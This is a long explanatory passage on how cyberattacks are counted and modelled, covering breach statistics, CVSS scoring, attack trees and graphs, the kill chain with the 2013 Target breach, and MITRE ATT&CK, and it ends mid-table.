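Ransomware appears in 48 percent of the breaches Verizon analyzed but only 13 percent of Mandiant's investigations. Verizon warns that ransomware may be overrepresented in its data because so many samples are available. Mandiant's clients also hire it to investigate spying and other intrusions that involve no ransom demand. An insurer like Coalition sees only policyholders who make a claim.

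Another problem is that Mandiant calculates its shares only from investigations in which it could identify the entry point. Verizon also treats "unknown" as unmeasured and leaves such entries out of its sample sizes. Suppose a firm investigates 100 intrusions, identifies the entry point in 50, and finds that 16 of those were exploits. It would report 32 percent, but the true share could be anywhere from 16 percent, if none of the other 50 were exploits, to 66 percent, if all of them were. A separate ransomware analysis by Google Cloud counts suspected as well as confirmed exploits and arrives at a third of incidents, compared with Mandiant's 27 percent.

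A phished password can count as either phishing or stolen credentials, the same difficulty the two analysts had with their 100 incidents. Mandiant's category of stolen credentials typically covers cases in which the first evidence is a login with a valid password. If an employee types a password into a fake page, investigators classify the case as phishing if they find the email and as stolen credentials if the email is gone. This can inflate the count of stolen credentials, but SANS, a security training organization, suggests that they may also be underreported as an entry point.

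In Verizon's data, the share of breaches involving stolen credentials depends on how they are counted. Stolen credentials were the entry point in 13 percent of breaches. The figure would have been 16 percent if some cases had not moved to a new category for pretexting, so about three points of the nine-point decline came from the change in coding. Counting every breach in which the attacker used stolen credentials at any stage gives 39 percent. All three figures are correct, but only the last shows how many breaches a second login check might have hindered.

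The definitions of "third party" differ even more, so Verizon's 48 percent and Mandiant's 5 percent can't be compared directly. Verizon includes data stolen from a supplier that stores it, intrusions through a supplier's connection, and breaches through a flaw in a supplier's software. Because of that last group, most exploited vulnerabilities count here as well as in their own row. Mandiant includes only attackers who use access to one organization to reach another.

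The ranking of entry points depends on how broad the categories are. Sophos (2026), in a report on its own investigations, groups stolen credentials, brute force and phishing as "identity-related" and finds them by far the most common way in. In Verizon's figures, phishing, stolen credentials and pretexting together make up 35 percent, more than the 31 percent for exploits. Exploits are therefore the most common entry point under Verizon's categories, but that is not a good reason to spend less on protecting passwords.

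### Attacks that never reach the records

These figures mostly leave out failed attacks, so they cannot show which entry point is the most dangerous per attempt. Phishing could account for 16 percent of breaches because it often works, or because attackers send so many emails that a few succeed. Verizon obtained data from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude language model, on 793 users Anthropic had acted against for malicious use. Of the techniques for getting in that these users sought help with, 44 percent involved phishing and 32 percent involved exploits, which hints at the second explanation. But requests to one AI company are a poor measure of what attackers try.

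For the same reason, the 48 percent for ransomware can't be read as a company's chance of being hit by it. The figure applies only to organizations whose breach was noticed and reached one of Verizon's contributors. In an appendix to Verizon's report, the risk expert Tony Martin-Vegue calls this misreading a common mistake.

The records also omit undetected intrusions, so they likely overstate the share of attacks that end in ransomware. In 44 percent of Mandiant's ransomware cases, the victim learned of the intrusion from the attacker, compared with 10 percent of other cases. The median time before discovery was 9 days for ransomware and 122 days for spying, and some spying is surely never discovered.

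Investigators often have to guess an attacker's motive. Mandiant could not determine the goal of 37 percent of the groups it encountered in 2025. It saw no attempt to make money in 70 percent of its investigations. It labels these "no observed monetization", which is sensible because the victim may have expelled the intruder before a planned ransom demand.

### Entry and impact in a vulnerability score

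The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) makes a similar separation for a single flaw, whether or not anyone has exploited it. Its base score runs from 0 to 10. In version 3.1, which is still widely used, one group of metrics describes how hard the flaw is to exploit and another describes the harm to confidentiality, integrity and availability. The first group includes *Attack Vector*, which can be network, adjacent network, local or physical.

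CVE-2025-53770, a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint document server, was one of the three vulnerabilities that Mandiant most often saw attackers exploit in 2025. An attacker on the Internet can run any code on the server without logging in. The attack vector is therefore "network" (which has the value 0.85), and the attacker needs no existing rights (0.85) and no action by a user (0.85). The attack complexity is low (0.77). The impact on each of the three properties is high (0.56), since someone who can run any code can read, change or delete what the server holds. The two parts of the score are:

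exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89

impact = 6.42 × (1 − (1 − 0.56)³) = 5.87

The sum is 9.76, which CVSS rounds up to 9.8. (The formula differs slightly for flaws whose effects spread beyond the vulnerable component's area of control.) If an attacker could exploit the same flaw only from an ordinary account on the server, the attack vector would be "local" (0.55) and the attacker would need some existing rights (0.62). The impact would still be 5.87, but exploitability would fall to 1.83 and the score to 7.8.

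The final score does not show this separation. A network flaw that only discloses data and one that only crashes the server can both score 7.5. Anyone protecting the customer file should look at the individual metrics published with the score, because only the first flaw would give the attacker a copy.

The attack vector in CVSS can also differ from the entry point. CVSS would class the flaw in the employee's document viewer as "local", even though the email came from the Internet, because the attacker relies on the employee to open the file on the computer. A company that patched only "network" flaws would leave this route open.

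CVSS rates what an attacker could do with a flaw, while VERIS records what happened. According to Mandiant, at least five groups exploited the SharePoint flaw, which has a CVSS score of 9.8. One group, which Mandiant suspects of spying for China, explored the networks it entered and secured its access. Another wanted money and installed ransomware. The score doesn't reflect this difference because CVSS has no metric for an attacker's goal.

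## Drawing the paths to one goal

A CVSS score describes a single flaw, but an attacker who wants the customer file usually needs several steps and can choose among several routes. Analysts can draw these steps and routes as an attack tree, which Schneier introduced in *Attack Trees* (1999). For a large network, a program can generate a similar diagram, called an attack graph, from a description of the machines and their connections.

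### OR nodes and AND nodes

The attacker's goal is the root of the tree. The analyst writes the ways to reach the goal under the root, then the ways to accomplish each of those, and so on down to the leaves, which are steps that the analyst does not divide further. Schneier's first example is opening a safe. The attacker can pick the lock, learn the combination, cut the safe open, or install it badly so that it is easy to open later. Any one of these is enough, so the root is an *OR node*. To learn the combination by eavesdropping, the attacker has to listen to a conversation and also get the owner to say the combination in it. Eavesdropping is therefore an *AND node*, a step that requires all of its parts.

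The analyst then gives each leaf a value and works out the values of the nodes above it. The simplest values are "possible" and "impossible". In Schneier's example, the only possible attacks on the safe are cutting it open and bribing the owner. The analyst can work out costs in a similar way. Schneier also mentions the probability of success as a value but gives no formula for it. If the steps are independent, so the outcome of one does not change the chances of another, the rules for combining their probabilities follow from probability theory.

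| Value | OR node | AND node |
|---|---|---|
| Possible or impossible | Possible if at least one child is | Possible only if all children are |
| Cost | The cheapest child | The sum of the children |
| Probability, for independent steps | 1 minus the product of the children's failure probabilities | The product of the children's probabilities |

At an OR node, the cost rule assumes that the attacker picks one alternative, while the probability rule assumes that the attacker tries them all. The cost and the probability at the root therefore don't describe the same attack.

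Schneier's second example is PGP, a program for encrypting email, and the goal is to read an encrypted message. Many branches of the tree avoid the encryption altogether. An attacker can record the victim's keystrokes or capture the screen when the victim reads the message. People worried about the length of PGP's encryption keys, though breaking the encryption was already one of the most expensive branches. A longer key makes that branch more expensive but doesn't change the cost at the root, because an OR node takes its value from its cheapest child.

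Analysts can also combine values, for example to find the cheapest attack that requires no special equipment. For the safe, this is a bribe of $20,000. If the owner raises the pay of the person who knows the combination, so that a bribe would cost $80,000, the cheapest such attack is to threaten that person, which costs $60,000.

### The customer file as a tree

Here is a small tree for the customer file. All of its numbers are invented, and the costs are in dollars.

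- **Goal: a copy of the customer file (OR)**
  - **Path A: use an employee's account (AND)**
    - Phish a password (probability 0.3, cost 300)
    - Log in without a second factor (0.5, cost 200)
  - **Path B: go through the web server (AND)**
    - Exploit a flaw in the web server (0.2, cost 2,000)
    - Reach the file server from there (0.5, cost 1,000)
  - **Path C: bribe an insider** (0.05, cost 10,000)

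A second factor is a second login check. The rule for AND nodes gives the values of the three paths.

| Path | Probability | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 | 300 + 200 = 500 |
| B | 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 | 2,000 + 1,000 = 3,000 |
| C | 0.05 | 10,000 |

The cheapest path costs 500. An attacker who tries all three fails only if every path fails, so the probability of success is:

1 − (0.85 × 0.90 × 0.95) = 1 − 0.727 = 0.273

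Adding the three probabilities would give 0.30, which is too high because it double-counts the cases in which more than one path would have worked.

An attacker who spends only 500 has a 15 percent chance of success, not 27 percent. Trying everything could cost as much as 13,500, though the average is lower, since an attacker who fails to phish a password does not go on to the login. Path A costs 300 + 0.3 × 200 = 360 on average, and path B costs 2,000 + 0.2 × 1,000 = 2,200. An attacker who tries A, then B, then C and stops after the first success spends on average:

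360 + 0.85 × 2,200 + 0.85 × 0.90 × 10,000 = 9,880

The bribe accounts for more than three quarters of this. For an attacker who cares only about money, a path is worth trying if the value of the file times the probability of success exceeds the average cost. The file must be worth more than 2,400 for path A, 22,000 for path B and 200,000 for path C. A thief who could sell the file for 5,000 would try phishing and then give up, so the relevant probability of success is 0.15.

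This is why Schneier wants analysts to combine the tree with what they know about the attackers. Organized criminals will pay for expensive attacks and risk prison, while bored graduate students seldom bribe anyone. The values of the leaves can also depend on the attacker. O'Reilly's *An Alternative*, a section on attack trees in a book about securing servers, bases its costs on an attacker who hires other people for each task. It suggests estimating time instead of money for a skilled attacker who works alone.

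### Where the arithmetic fails

The calculation for path A multiplies 0.3 by 0.5. This is correct only if 0.5 is the chance that the login works *for an employee who fell for the email*. Suppose 0.5 is instead the average over all employees, and those who fall for phishing are mostly the ones who never set up a second factor. The login might then work for 80 percent of the employees who fell for the email, which raises path A's chance of success to 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24. If the analyst knows only the two averages, the true value could be anywhere from 0 to 0.3.

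Correlation between alternatives has the opposite effect. Suppose there is an even chance that the company is careless, which doubles the probability of each path, and an even chance that it is so careful that no path works. The average probabilities of the three paths are still 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05. But the chance that at least one of them works is now:

0.5 × (1 − 0.70 × 0.80 × 0.90) = 0.248

This is less than 0.273 because the paths now tend to succeed or fail together. So when steps tend to succeed together, the independence rule underestimates the probability of success at an AND node and overestimates it at an OR node. These errors don't reliably cancel, since a tree may have many nodes of one kind and few of the other.

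Paths that share a step are correlated. *A Scalable Approach to Attack Graph Generation* (Ou, Boyer and McQueen, 2006) gives an example in which an attacker who controls a web server can change files on a file server either by exploiting a flaw in the file server's software or by taking advantage of careless file-sharing settings. Suppose path B also had two ways to continue from the web server, each with a probability of 0.5. Each complete path would have a probability of 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10, and treating the two as independent would give 1 − 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.19. But both fail if the attacker can't take over the web server, so the correct figure is 0.2 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.15. To get it, the analyst must enter the shared step (a choke point) only once and put the OR node below it.

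Forgetting a branch can do more harm than getting a number wrong. Suppose the company's accountant has a copy of the file, and an attacker could get it from the accountant with a probability of 0.2 at a cost of 400. Adding this branch raises the overall probability from 0.273 to 0.419 and lowers the cost of the cheapest attack to 400. Forgetting an alternative can only make the system look safer than it is. The administrators who shut down their mail to stop the Morris worm made this kind of mistake. Schneier recommends giving the tree to someone else to add what is missing, and repeating this, perhaps over several months. He admits that there is always a chance of having forgotten an attack.

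The tree also has fixed values, while a real attacker learns during the attack. Suppose the attacker phishes a password, but the second factor blocks the login, so path A fails. If the same password works on the file server, the value of path B's second step might rise from 0.5 to 0.9, which would raise path B from 0.10 to 0.18. The company can learn too. If the employee reports the email and the administrators repair the web server that afternoon, path B closes. In both cases the result depends on the order in which the attacker tries the paths, and the tree doesn't record that order.

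### Attack graphs and network states

Sheyner and colleagues write in *Automated Generation and Analysis of Attack Graphs* (2002) that drawing attack graphs by hand is impractical beyond about a hundred nodes. In *Tools for Generating and Analyzing Attack Graphs*, Sheyner and Wing reproduce a graph that testers at Sandia National Laboratories drew by hand, and describe such graphs as covering a whiteboard from floor to ceiling and wall to wall. In an automated approach, the analyst describes the network and the attacker's possible actions, and a program finds the paths.

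In Sheyner's method, a *state* is a complete list of the relevant facts at one moment, such as which services run on each machine, which machines can connect to each other, and what rights the attacker has on each. Every action has *preconditions*, which must be true before the attacker can carry it out, and *effects*, which change the state. The first action in path B requires a flawed program on the web server and a connection to that server from the Internet, and it gives the attacker control of the server. The second action requires control of the web server and a firewall that lets the web server contact the file server. The analysis program finds that the first action makes the second possible, so nobody has to draw path B.

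The program that does this is a *model checker*, which engineers normally use to test whether a design can ever reach a forbidden state. Here the forbidden state is the attacker's goal. An ordinary model checker stops after finding one sequence that leads there. Sheyner and colleagues modified theirs to keep all such sequences and to drop every state from which the attacker can't reach the goal. They call the resulting graph exhaustive, but it covers only what the analyst described. If the analyst leaves out an action or a connection, the program misses the paths that use it, as a person would. Sheyner and Wing warn that scanning the network from outside usually finds only part of the information the description needs.

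The state can also include what the attacker knows. In Sheyner and Wing's example, the attacker can exploit a chat program only after scanning the network and finding it. The only knowledge their model records is whether the scan has taken place. They could have also recorded what the scan found, but that would have added more states.

A graph of states can also represent an attacker who chooses each step after seeing the result of the last one. Longstaff and Wing (2004), in *Information Assurance Science and Engineering Project*, reprint the 2002 paper, which includes such a calculation. The attacker wants full control of a database machine without setting off an alarm. Sheyner and colleagues assigned arbitrary detection probabilities of 0.8, 0.5, 0.95 and 0.2 to four kinds of attack. If the alarm system monitored all four, the attacker would stay undetected with a probability of only 0.2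 × 0.5 × 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.004. The program found a strategy that raises this probability to 0.2. The attacker first takes over a neighboring machine, at an 80 percent risk of detection, and does everything else from there, unmonitored by the alarm system. The calculation assumes that the attacker knows the network and all the probabilities in advance, so it covers an attacker who adapts, but not one who discovers something unexpected.

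### Path explosion

Sheyner and colleagues first tested a network with two target machines behind a firewall and four kinds of attack. Their model described it with 91 yes-or-no variables, which allow 2⁹¹ combinations, but only 101 states were reachable. The tool ran in about 5 seconds. They then added two machines, four kinds of attack and several vulnerabilities. The resulting graph had 5,948 nodes and 68,364 edges (an edge is a step from one state to another), and the tool took two hours.

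A simplified case shows the cause of this growth. Suppose an attacker can take over any of ten machines, in any order. Each machine is either under the attacker's control or not, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states. With twenty machines there are 1,048,576, and each further machine doubles the number. The number of paths grows even faster. The attacker can take over all ten machines in 10 × 9 × 8 × … × 1 = 3,628,800 orders, and the graph contains each order as a separate path. These paths differ only in the order of the takeovers, and for a company protecting the machines, most of them are the same attack.

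Ammann, Wijesekera and Kaushik (2002), in *Scalable, Graph-Based Network Vulnerability Analysis*, avoid the explosion by assuming *monotonicity*, which means that no successful step ever makes another step impossible. The attacker then never has to go back, and the order of steps no longer matters. A program only needs to establish whether the attacker can capture each machine, instead of examining every combination of captured machines. For ten machines, it has to establish ten facts instead of examining 1,024 states.

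The assumption is not always true. In Sheyner and Wing's example, exploiting the web server also shuts down its web service, so a later step that needed the service would fail. An attacker who sets off an alarm may also lose access already gained. Ou, Boyer and McQueen reply that nearly all attacks, including these, have their causes in the configuration of the network, so an analyst looking for those causes can ignore such details. This is reasonable for an administrator deciding what to repair, but less suitable for someone who wants to know which attacks would go unnoticed, because whether an alarm sounds can depend on which machine the attacker captures first.

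### Logical rules in MulVAL

Ou, Govindavajhala and Appel (2005) use the same assumption in *MulVAL*, a tool that applies 24 general logical rules to facts about a network, which mostly come from scanners and firewall settings. Under one rule, roughly, if a program has a flaw that gives an outsider control, and the attacker can send data to it, then the attacker can run code on its machine with the program's rights. Under another, an attacker who can run code on one machine can reach every machine that the first one may contact. The tool adds each conclusion to its facts and continues until nothing new follows. It then compares the result with the company's policy on who may access which data.

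Ou and colleagues analyzed three groups of machines managed by the administrators of a real network with about seven hundred users. The workstations had four known vulnerabilities, but only one, in an image library, gave an outsider access to the users' files. Exploiting the other three required an account on the workstation, which only trusted users had. The administrators repaired only the flaw in the image library, so they did not have to restart the machines, as repairing the others would have required.

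| Tool | Network | Size of the graph | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheyner's tool | 2 target machines | 101 reachable states | about 5 seconds |
| Sheyner's tool | 2 more machines and 4 more kinds of attack | 68,364 edges | 2 hours |
| Sheyner's tool, run by Ou, Boyer and McQueen | 10 machines with 5 vulnerabilities each | 10 million edges | about 15 minutes |
| MulVAL | The real network, as 3 machines | no graph | 0.08 seconds |
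| MulVAL | 1,000 simulated machines | no graph | 3.85 seconds |
| MulVAL | 2,000 simulated machines | no graph | 15.8 seconds |

The times are not strictly comparable. Sheyner's tool produced 10 million edges in less time than it had earlier needed for 68,364, presumably because its developers had removed a bottleneck mentioned in the first paper. The MulVAL times cover only the reasoning and leave out scanning, which took almost four minutes for a single machine, although many machines can run the scan at once. Still, differences in hardware and software can't explain why one tool's running time grew exponentially while the other handled thousands of machines in seconds. According to Ou, Boyer and McQueen, *An Annotated Review of Past Papers on Attack Graphs* (Lippmann and Ingols, 2005) found that no earlier system had analyzed a network of more than 20 machines.

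None of these figures is a count of complete paths. The first version of MulVAL could list paths one by one, but when Ou, Boyer and McQueen tried this on a real network of 20 machines, the number of paths exploded again. They instead used a *logical attack graph*, in which each fact appears only once, linked to the facts it depends on. It resembles an attack tree whose branches can meet again. Its size grows at most with the square of the number of machines, because the most demanding rule involves a pair of machines. Ou and colleagues generated such graphs for 1,000 fully connected machines. One can still derive a complete list of paths from the graph, but the list may be too long to use.

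MulVAL has no rules for flaws that only disclose or alter information, because the vulnerability database it used did not specify which information. According to Ou and colleagues, the tool could handle 84 percent of the known vulnerabilities in one version of Linux. The rest could include a flaw that lets an outsider read the customer file without taking over a machine. MulVAL would miss that path even if the scanner had found the flaw.

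The tool can at least look for some paths that nobody knows about yet. An administrator can have it assume that a program has an undiscovered flaw, and it tries each program in turn. For 1,000 machines and 20 programs, this took 12 seconds with one unknown flaw and 273 seconds with two, since there are 190 pairs of programs. This covers only unknown flaws in known programs, so it would not find the accountant's copy of the file.

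### Trees written by language models

A language model could suggest branches that the analyst did not think of, and it does not need a formal description of the network. In *ThreatForest*, Leo, Dykyi and colleagues (2026) describe a system they built at Amazon that reads an application's source code, lists threats to it, and writes an attack tree for each threat. They tested it on seven sample applications, using a language model from September 2025. For each application, the system listed 12 threats and wrote trees with about 240 steps in total. For one application, a chatbot, it wrote only nine trees for the 12 threats.

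Leo and colleagues report average quality scores between 0.63 and 0.68 for the threats, the trees and the proposed countermeasures, on a scale where 0.5 means "acceptable" and 0.75 means "good". Three language models, not human experts, rated each item, and a fourth could confirm or lower the ratings but not raise them. This guards against generous ratings, but not against missing branches. The raters worked from the same summary of the application as the system that wrote the trees, so if the summary omitted a component, they could not notice that the attacks on it were missing. A better test would compare the trees with trees that experts drew independently.

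The system did much worse at matching each step to an entry in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. The raters accepted only 28.9 percent of 1,683 matches, and between 20 and 44 percent for individual applications. In one tree, the system matched the starting condition that an insider already has certain rights to a technique for running code. A smaller program, not the language model, made these matches by choosing the catalogue entry whose description was most similar to the step. Its threshold for similarity was so low that it rejected only one of 1,585 steps. When Leo and colleagues had the language model do the whole job in a single call, the raters accepted 63 percent of the matches. The poor result is therefore mainly evidence against the smaller program, though the language model also got more than a third of its matches wrong.

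The errors can also change the probability of a whole path, because the system calculates each step's chance of success partly from how similar the step is to the catalogue entry it was matched with. These probabilities are no better founded than the invented ones for the customer file, but they look more objective because a program calculated them. Leo and colleagues also define an attack path as any line from the root to a leaf and treat each one as a complete attack, which works for OR nodes but not for AND nodes. By their definition, the customer-file tree has five paths instead of three, including one in which the attacker phishes a password but doesn't use it.

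## Following the attacker after first contact

An attack tree shows the routes an attacker could take, but after an intrusion an analyst has to describe the route the attacker actually took, most of which lies between the entry point and the goal. Security staff commonly use two schemes to describe it. The *kill chain* divides an attack into successive stages, while MITRE ATT&CK lists the purposes a single step can have and the known ways to achieve each.

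### The seven stages of the kill chain

"Kill chain" is a US military term for the steps from finding a target to checking whether the weapon worked. The military calls it a chain because a failure at any step interrupts the whole process. Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin (2011) adapted the idea to computer intrusions in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*. They worked for the defense company Lockheed Martin and were concerned with well-funded groups that spend years trying to copy sensitive information.

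| Stage | What the attacker does | In the theft of the customer file |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Selects and researches targets | Finds an employee's email address online |
| Weaponization | Packs a remote-control program into a file, with code that exploits a flaw | Prepares a document for the outdated viewer |
| Delivery | Gets the file to the target | Sends it as an email attachment |
| Exploitation | Makes the code run, through a flaw or by tricking the user | The employee opens the document and the flaw starts the program |
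| Installation | Sets up a back door (a hidden way to return) | The program installs itself on the employee's computer |
| Command and control | Opens a channel between the victim's machine and an outside server | The program contacts the attacker and waits for commands |
| Actions on objectives | Pursues the original goal | Searches the server and copies the file |

Hutchins and colleagues argue that a single countermeasure at any of the seven stages is enough to stop the attack, because the attacker has to complete them all. In an attack tree, the chain would be one AND node with seven children.

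This holds for a single attempt, but attackers can try again. Suppose an attacker has a 70 percent chance of getting past the defenses at each of seven stages. The chance of completing all seven is 0.7⁷ ≈ 0.0824. With ten independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − 0.0824)¹⁰ ≈ 0.58.

Hutchins and colleagues would reply that the attempts are not independent. Attackers reuse tools and servers because replacing them for every attempt would cost too much, so defenders who study one attempt are better prepared for the next. They therefore reject the common belief that attackers have a built-in advantage. Their argument, which they illustrate with a case from their own company, depends on how much attackers reuse.

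### Three linked attempts in 2009

In March 2009, Lockheed Martin's security staff blocked three emails with harmful attachments. The first appeared to come from a real employee of an aerospace institute and went to only five people, all of whom had received similar emails before.

| | March 3 | March 4 | March 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender's email address | A | A | B |
| Internet address the sender connected from | 1 | 2 | 2 |
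| Subject | Aerospace committees | Missile defense conference | Celebrities without makeup |
| Attachment | PDF | PDF | PowerPoint |
| Flaw | In Adobe's PDF software, known but not yet repaired | The same | In PowerPoint, unknown until then |
| Encryption of the hidden program | Method X, key 1 | Method X, key 1 | Method X, key 2 |
| Installer and back door | The same | The same | The same |
| Control server | The same | The same | The same |

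By the third attempt, the attacker was exploiting a different flaw and had changed almost everything the recipients could see. Microsoft acknowledged the PowerPoint flaw ten days later and did not fix it until May, so installing every available update would not have helped. The staff recognized the third attempt by what it still shared with the first two. All three arrived by email, so a yearly count like Verizon's would not distinguish them. An analyst can see how they differ and what they share only by comparing them stage by stage.

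Attackers do not always keep the later stages constant. In another illustration by Hutchins and colleagues, covering seven months, the attacker kept the exploit but changed the packaging and delivery. Analysts therefore have to look at every stage, including those the attack never reached. When they find an intruder's back door, they work backward to learn how it arrived, since the attacker must already have completed the earlier stages. When they block an email, they also take the attachment apart to see what it would have done. If they had only deleted the March 23 email, they would not have learned about the PowerPoint flaw, and the attacker could have used it again by another route.

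The case shows that reuse happens, but not how often, because the staff linked the attempts by their shared features. If the same group had sent a fourth email with a new back door, a new server and new encryption, it would have looked like somebody else's work. The last stage is also empty in all three records, because the staff stopped every attempt before the attacker could act. The analysts could describe the method in detail but had no direct evidence of the goal.

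### The Target breach, stage by stage

In November and December 2013, thieves copied data from about 40 million payment cards and the personal details of up to 70 million customers from the American retailer Target. *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014), a report by the majority staff of the Senate Commerce Committee, traces the theft through the seven stages of the kill chain. The staff relied on press reports and published expert analyses because Target had not finished its own investigation, and several steps are unconfirmed.

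| Stage | What the staff placed there | What might have stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | The attackers may have found Target's suppliers and details of its network through Internet searches | Publishing less about suppliers |
| Weaponization | They probably hid malware in a PDF or Office document | Anti-malware software with real-time protection at the supplier |
| Delivery | They emailed it to a supplier, obtained its login for Target's network, and later put their own program on the payment terminals | A second login check for suppliers |
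| Exploitation | The program recorded card data | Acting on the alerts |
| Installation | They moved deeper into Target's network, perhaps through a default account | Removing unneeded default accounts |
| Command and control | They kept a connection to the network for over a month | Stricter firewalls |
| Actions on objectives | They sent the data to outside servers for two weeks | Allowing uploads only to approved servers |

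The supplier was Fazio Mechanical Services, a refrigeration contractor in Pennsylvania, which could log in to Target's network to send bills and manage projects. The attackers stole its credentials with infected emails at least two months before the theft of card data began. They first entered Target's network on November 12. By the end of the month, they had installed their malware on most of the payment terminals. It read the card data from a terminal's memory in the moment before encryption. The standard version sold for about $2,000 on criminal forums. A manager at the security company McAfee called the malware "absolutely unsophisticated and uninteresting", while an official at the Department of Homeland Security called it "incredibly sophisticated".

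It is unclear how the attackers got from a billing system to the payment terminals, which was the most important step in the attack and the one with the least evidence. A former member of Target's security team thought Target had probably not fully isolated the suppliers' portal from the rest of the network. Another theory is that the attackers used a default account belonging to a program for managing computers, but nobody has explained how they would have known the password.

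Target's detection system, made by FireEye, raised an alert each time the attackers installed a version of the program that moved the data out, on November 30, December 2 and December 3. Target's antivirus software also flagged the same server around November 28. The first card data left the network on December 2, so Target's staff had about two days to act on the first FireEye alert before any data was lost. They did not act on it or let the system delete the program automatically. Target learned of the breach from the Department of Justice on December 12. The alerts had the generic name "malware.binary", and the Senate staff concede that Target's employees may have taken them for false alarms if the system raised them often.

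Target had passed a payment security inspection in September 2013. The inspection covered the part of the network that handles cards, where the rules required a second login check for remote access. The attackers came in through the billing system, which was technically outside that part. With an attack tree for the goal "copy card data", somebody might have asked whether a path ran from the billing system to the card network.

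The staff also compiled the list of missed chances in hindsight. They knew which supplier, alert and server mattered, whereas Target had many suppliers and presumably many alerts. The staff themselves compare finding the outgoing data on Target's busy network to looking for a needle in a haystack.

### Objections to the kill chain

The staff had trouble fitting the breach into the stages. They put the recording of card data under exploitation, but it belongs under actions on objectives by the definitions of Hutchins and colleagues. They also put movement through the network two rows below the installation of the program on the terminals, although the attackers had to move through the network to reach the terminals. The breach fits better as two chains, one to obtain the supplier's password and another that began with its use.

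This is an example of the most common objection to the model, that its stages follow a fixed order. Microsoft points out that attackers sometimes skip stages. A related objection is that the model focuses on malware and the network boundary. The first six stages lead up to the attacker's control of one machine, and the seventh covers everything after that. The attacker who phishes a password and logs in to the file server needs no harmful document, back door or control server, so the analyst would leave three stages empty. Hutchins and colleagues mention movement between machines only as one possible action in the last stage.

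*Using an Expanded Cyber Kill Chain Model to Increase Attack Resiliency* (Malone, 2016) keeps the original chain and adds two more: an "internal kill chain" for the attacker's work inside the network and a "target manipulation kill chain" for the final system. For the Target breach, the expanded model would separate the movement between systems from the work on the payment terminals.

The attacker's files in the 2009 case contained traces of the first two stages, research and preparation. This partly answers another objection from critics, that a company cannot observe these stages because they happen elsewhere. The PDF of March 3 displayed a harmless form identical to one on the aerospace institute's website, which revealed where the attacker had been looking. The encryption inside the attachments showed how the attacker had prepared them. The company could not have stopped either stage,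 but it could use these traces to recognize the next attempt.

The kill chain is a poor description of insider attacks. A clerk who is bribed to hand over the customer file delivers no weapon and installs nothing. Hutchins and colleagues wrote about espionage from outside and cite separate staged models for insiders, so this is more a limit of scope than a mistake. However, a company would be mistaken to treat the seven stages as a complete list of dangers. *Comprehensive Cyberattack Chain* (2023), a paper from the University of Amsterdam, also criticizes the scope of such models, describing them as technological and mainly reactive and noting that they leave out, for example, the spread of false information online.

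The *Unified Kill Chain* is the most extensive response. Pols created it by combining the kill chain with ATT&CK in *Modeling Fancy Bear Cyber Attacks*, a Leiden University thesis named after a Russian hacking group. It has 18 stages and covers what the attacker does both outside and inside the network. An attack need not include every stage, so the model fits both the stolen password and the two-part Target breach.

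But the longer model makes it harder to tell where a countermeasure will stop the attack. A countermeasure at one stage works only if the attacker *must* pass through that stage. If stages are optional, an attacker may be able to skip a blocked one. The defender then has to find out which stages this attacker can't avoid, and a list of stages doesn't include that information. *Breaking the cyber kill chain by modelling* keeps the original seven stages because they are so popular. They are probably good enough for explaining one intrusion to managers, but too coarse for comparing the methods of many attackers.

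### Tactics and techniques in ATT&CK

ATT&CK stands for Adversarial Tactics, Techniques, and Common Knowledge. MITRE (2026), the American nonprofit that maintains it, describes it as a knowledge base "grounded in real-world observations". A *tactic* is the attacker's purpose at one step, and a *technique* is a way of achieving it. A *sub-technique* is a more specific version of a technique. For example, phishing with an attachment is a sub-technique of phishing.

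The table shows how an analyst could record the email attack on the customer file.

| Step | Tactic (why) | Technique (how) |
|---|---|---|
| Send the email | Initial Access | Phishing |
| Run the program through the viewer's flaw | Execution | Exploitation for client execution |
| Control the employee's computer | Command and Control | Remote access tools |
| Look for the customer records | Discovery | File and directory discovery |
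| Copy the file from the server | Collection | Data from network shared drive |
| Send it out | Exfiltration | Exfiltration over the control channel |

The tactics do not have to occur in this order, and the attacker can return to one several times. This flexibility avoids the problem with the Target breach, but a plain list of techniques loses the sequence. The analysts of the 100 incidents disagreed over whether phishing or the stolen password came first, and either order would produce the same list. ATT&CK records many more alternatives than the kill chain, but an analyst who also wants the order that the kill chain records has to number the steps.

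The same technique can serve different tactics. Until April 2026, ATT&CK listed the use of valid accounts under four of them. With a stolen password, an attacker can get into a network (Initial Access), return to it later (Persistence), gain further rights (Privilege Escalation), or pass for an ordinary employee (Defense Evasion). The server logs a successful login each time, so the analyst has to look at what the attacker did before and after it to identify the tactic.

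The goals in an attack therefore form a hierarchy. An attacker who wants the customer file needs access to the file server, which requires an employee's password, so the attacker has to persuade the employee to type it into a fake page. Each of these steps is the goal of the one before it and a means to the one after it. The same is true of every node between the root and the leaves of the attack tree. In a real case, the Fazio password was the goal of the emails to the supplier and the first step in the attack on Target.

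The tactics do not include the top level of this hierarchy. "Exfiltration" means that the attacker wanted to get data out. The analyst needs a separate field to record whether the attacker meant to sell the data, publish it or hand it to a government.

### Splitting a tactic by intent

MITRE revises ATT&CK regularly. In April 2026, version 19 split the Defense Evasion tactic into Stealth and Defense Impairment, according to that month's edition of MITRE's *Updates* (2026). The old tactic covered both attempts to go unnoticed by defenses that keep working and attempts to stop defenses from working.

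The Target attackers hid their activity by disguising the program that moved the data out as a legitimate product and sending the data only between 10 a.m. and 6 p.m., presumably so that it would be lost in the normal traffic. The alarms still worked and went off. If the attackers had switched off the detection system, that would have been Defense Impairment, and the company would have needed a different response. Staff need better detection to find a disguised program, but they can notice a disabled alarm just by checking whether it is still running.

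Some actions could belong to either tactic. An attacker who deletes a server's log may want to hide one login or to leave the security staff without records for weeks. Howard and Longstaff's "intentional" denial of service has the same problem. The split is still an improvement, because the action usually shows which goal the attacker had.

Version 20 followed on October 13, 2026. The October edition of MITRE's *Updates* (2026) gives these counts for Enterprise, the part of ATT&CK that covers company networks. Mobile devices and industrial control systems have their own lists.

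| Enterprise | Version 19 (April) | Version 20 (October) |
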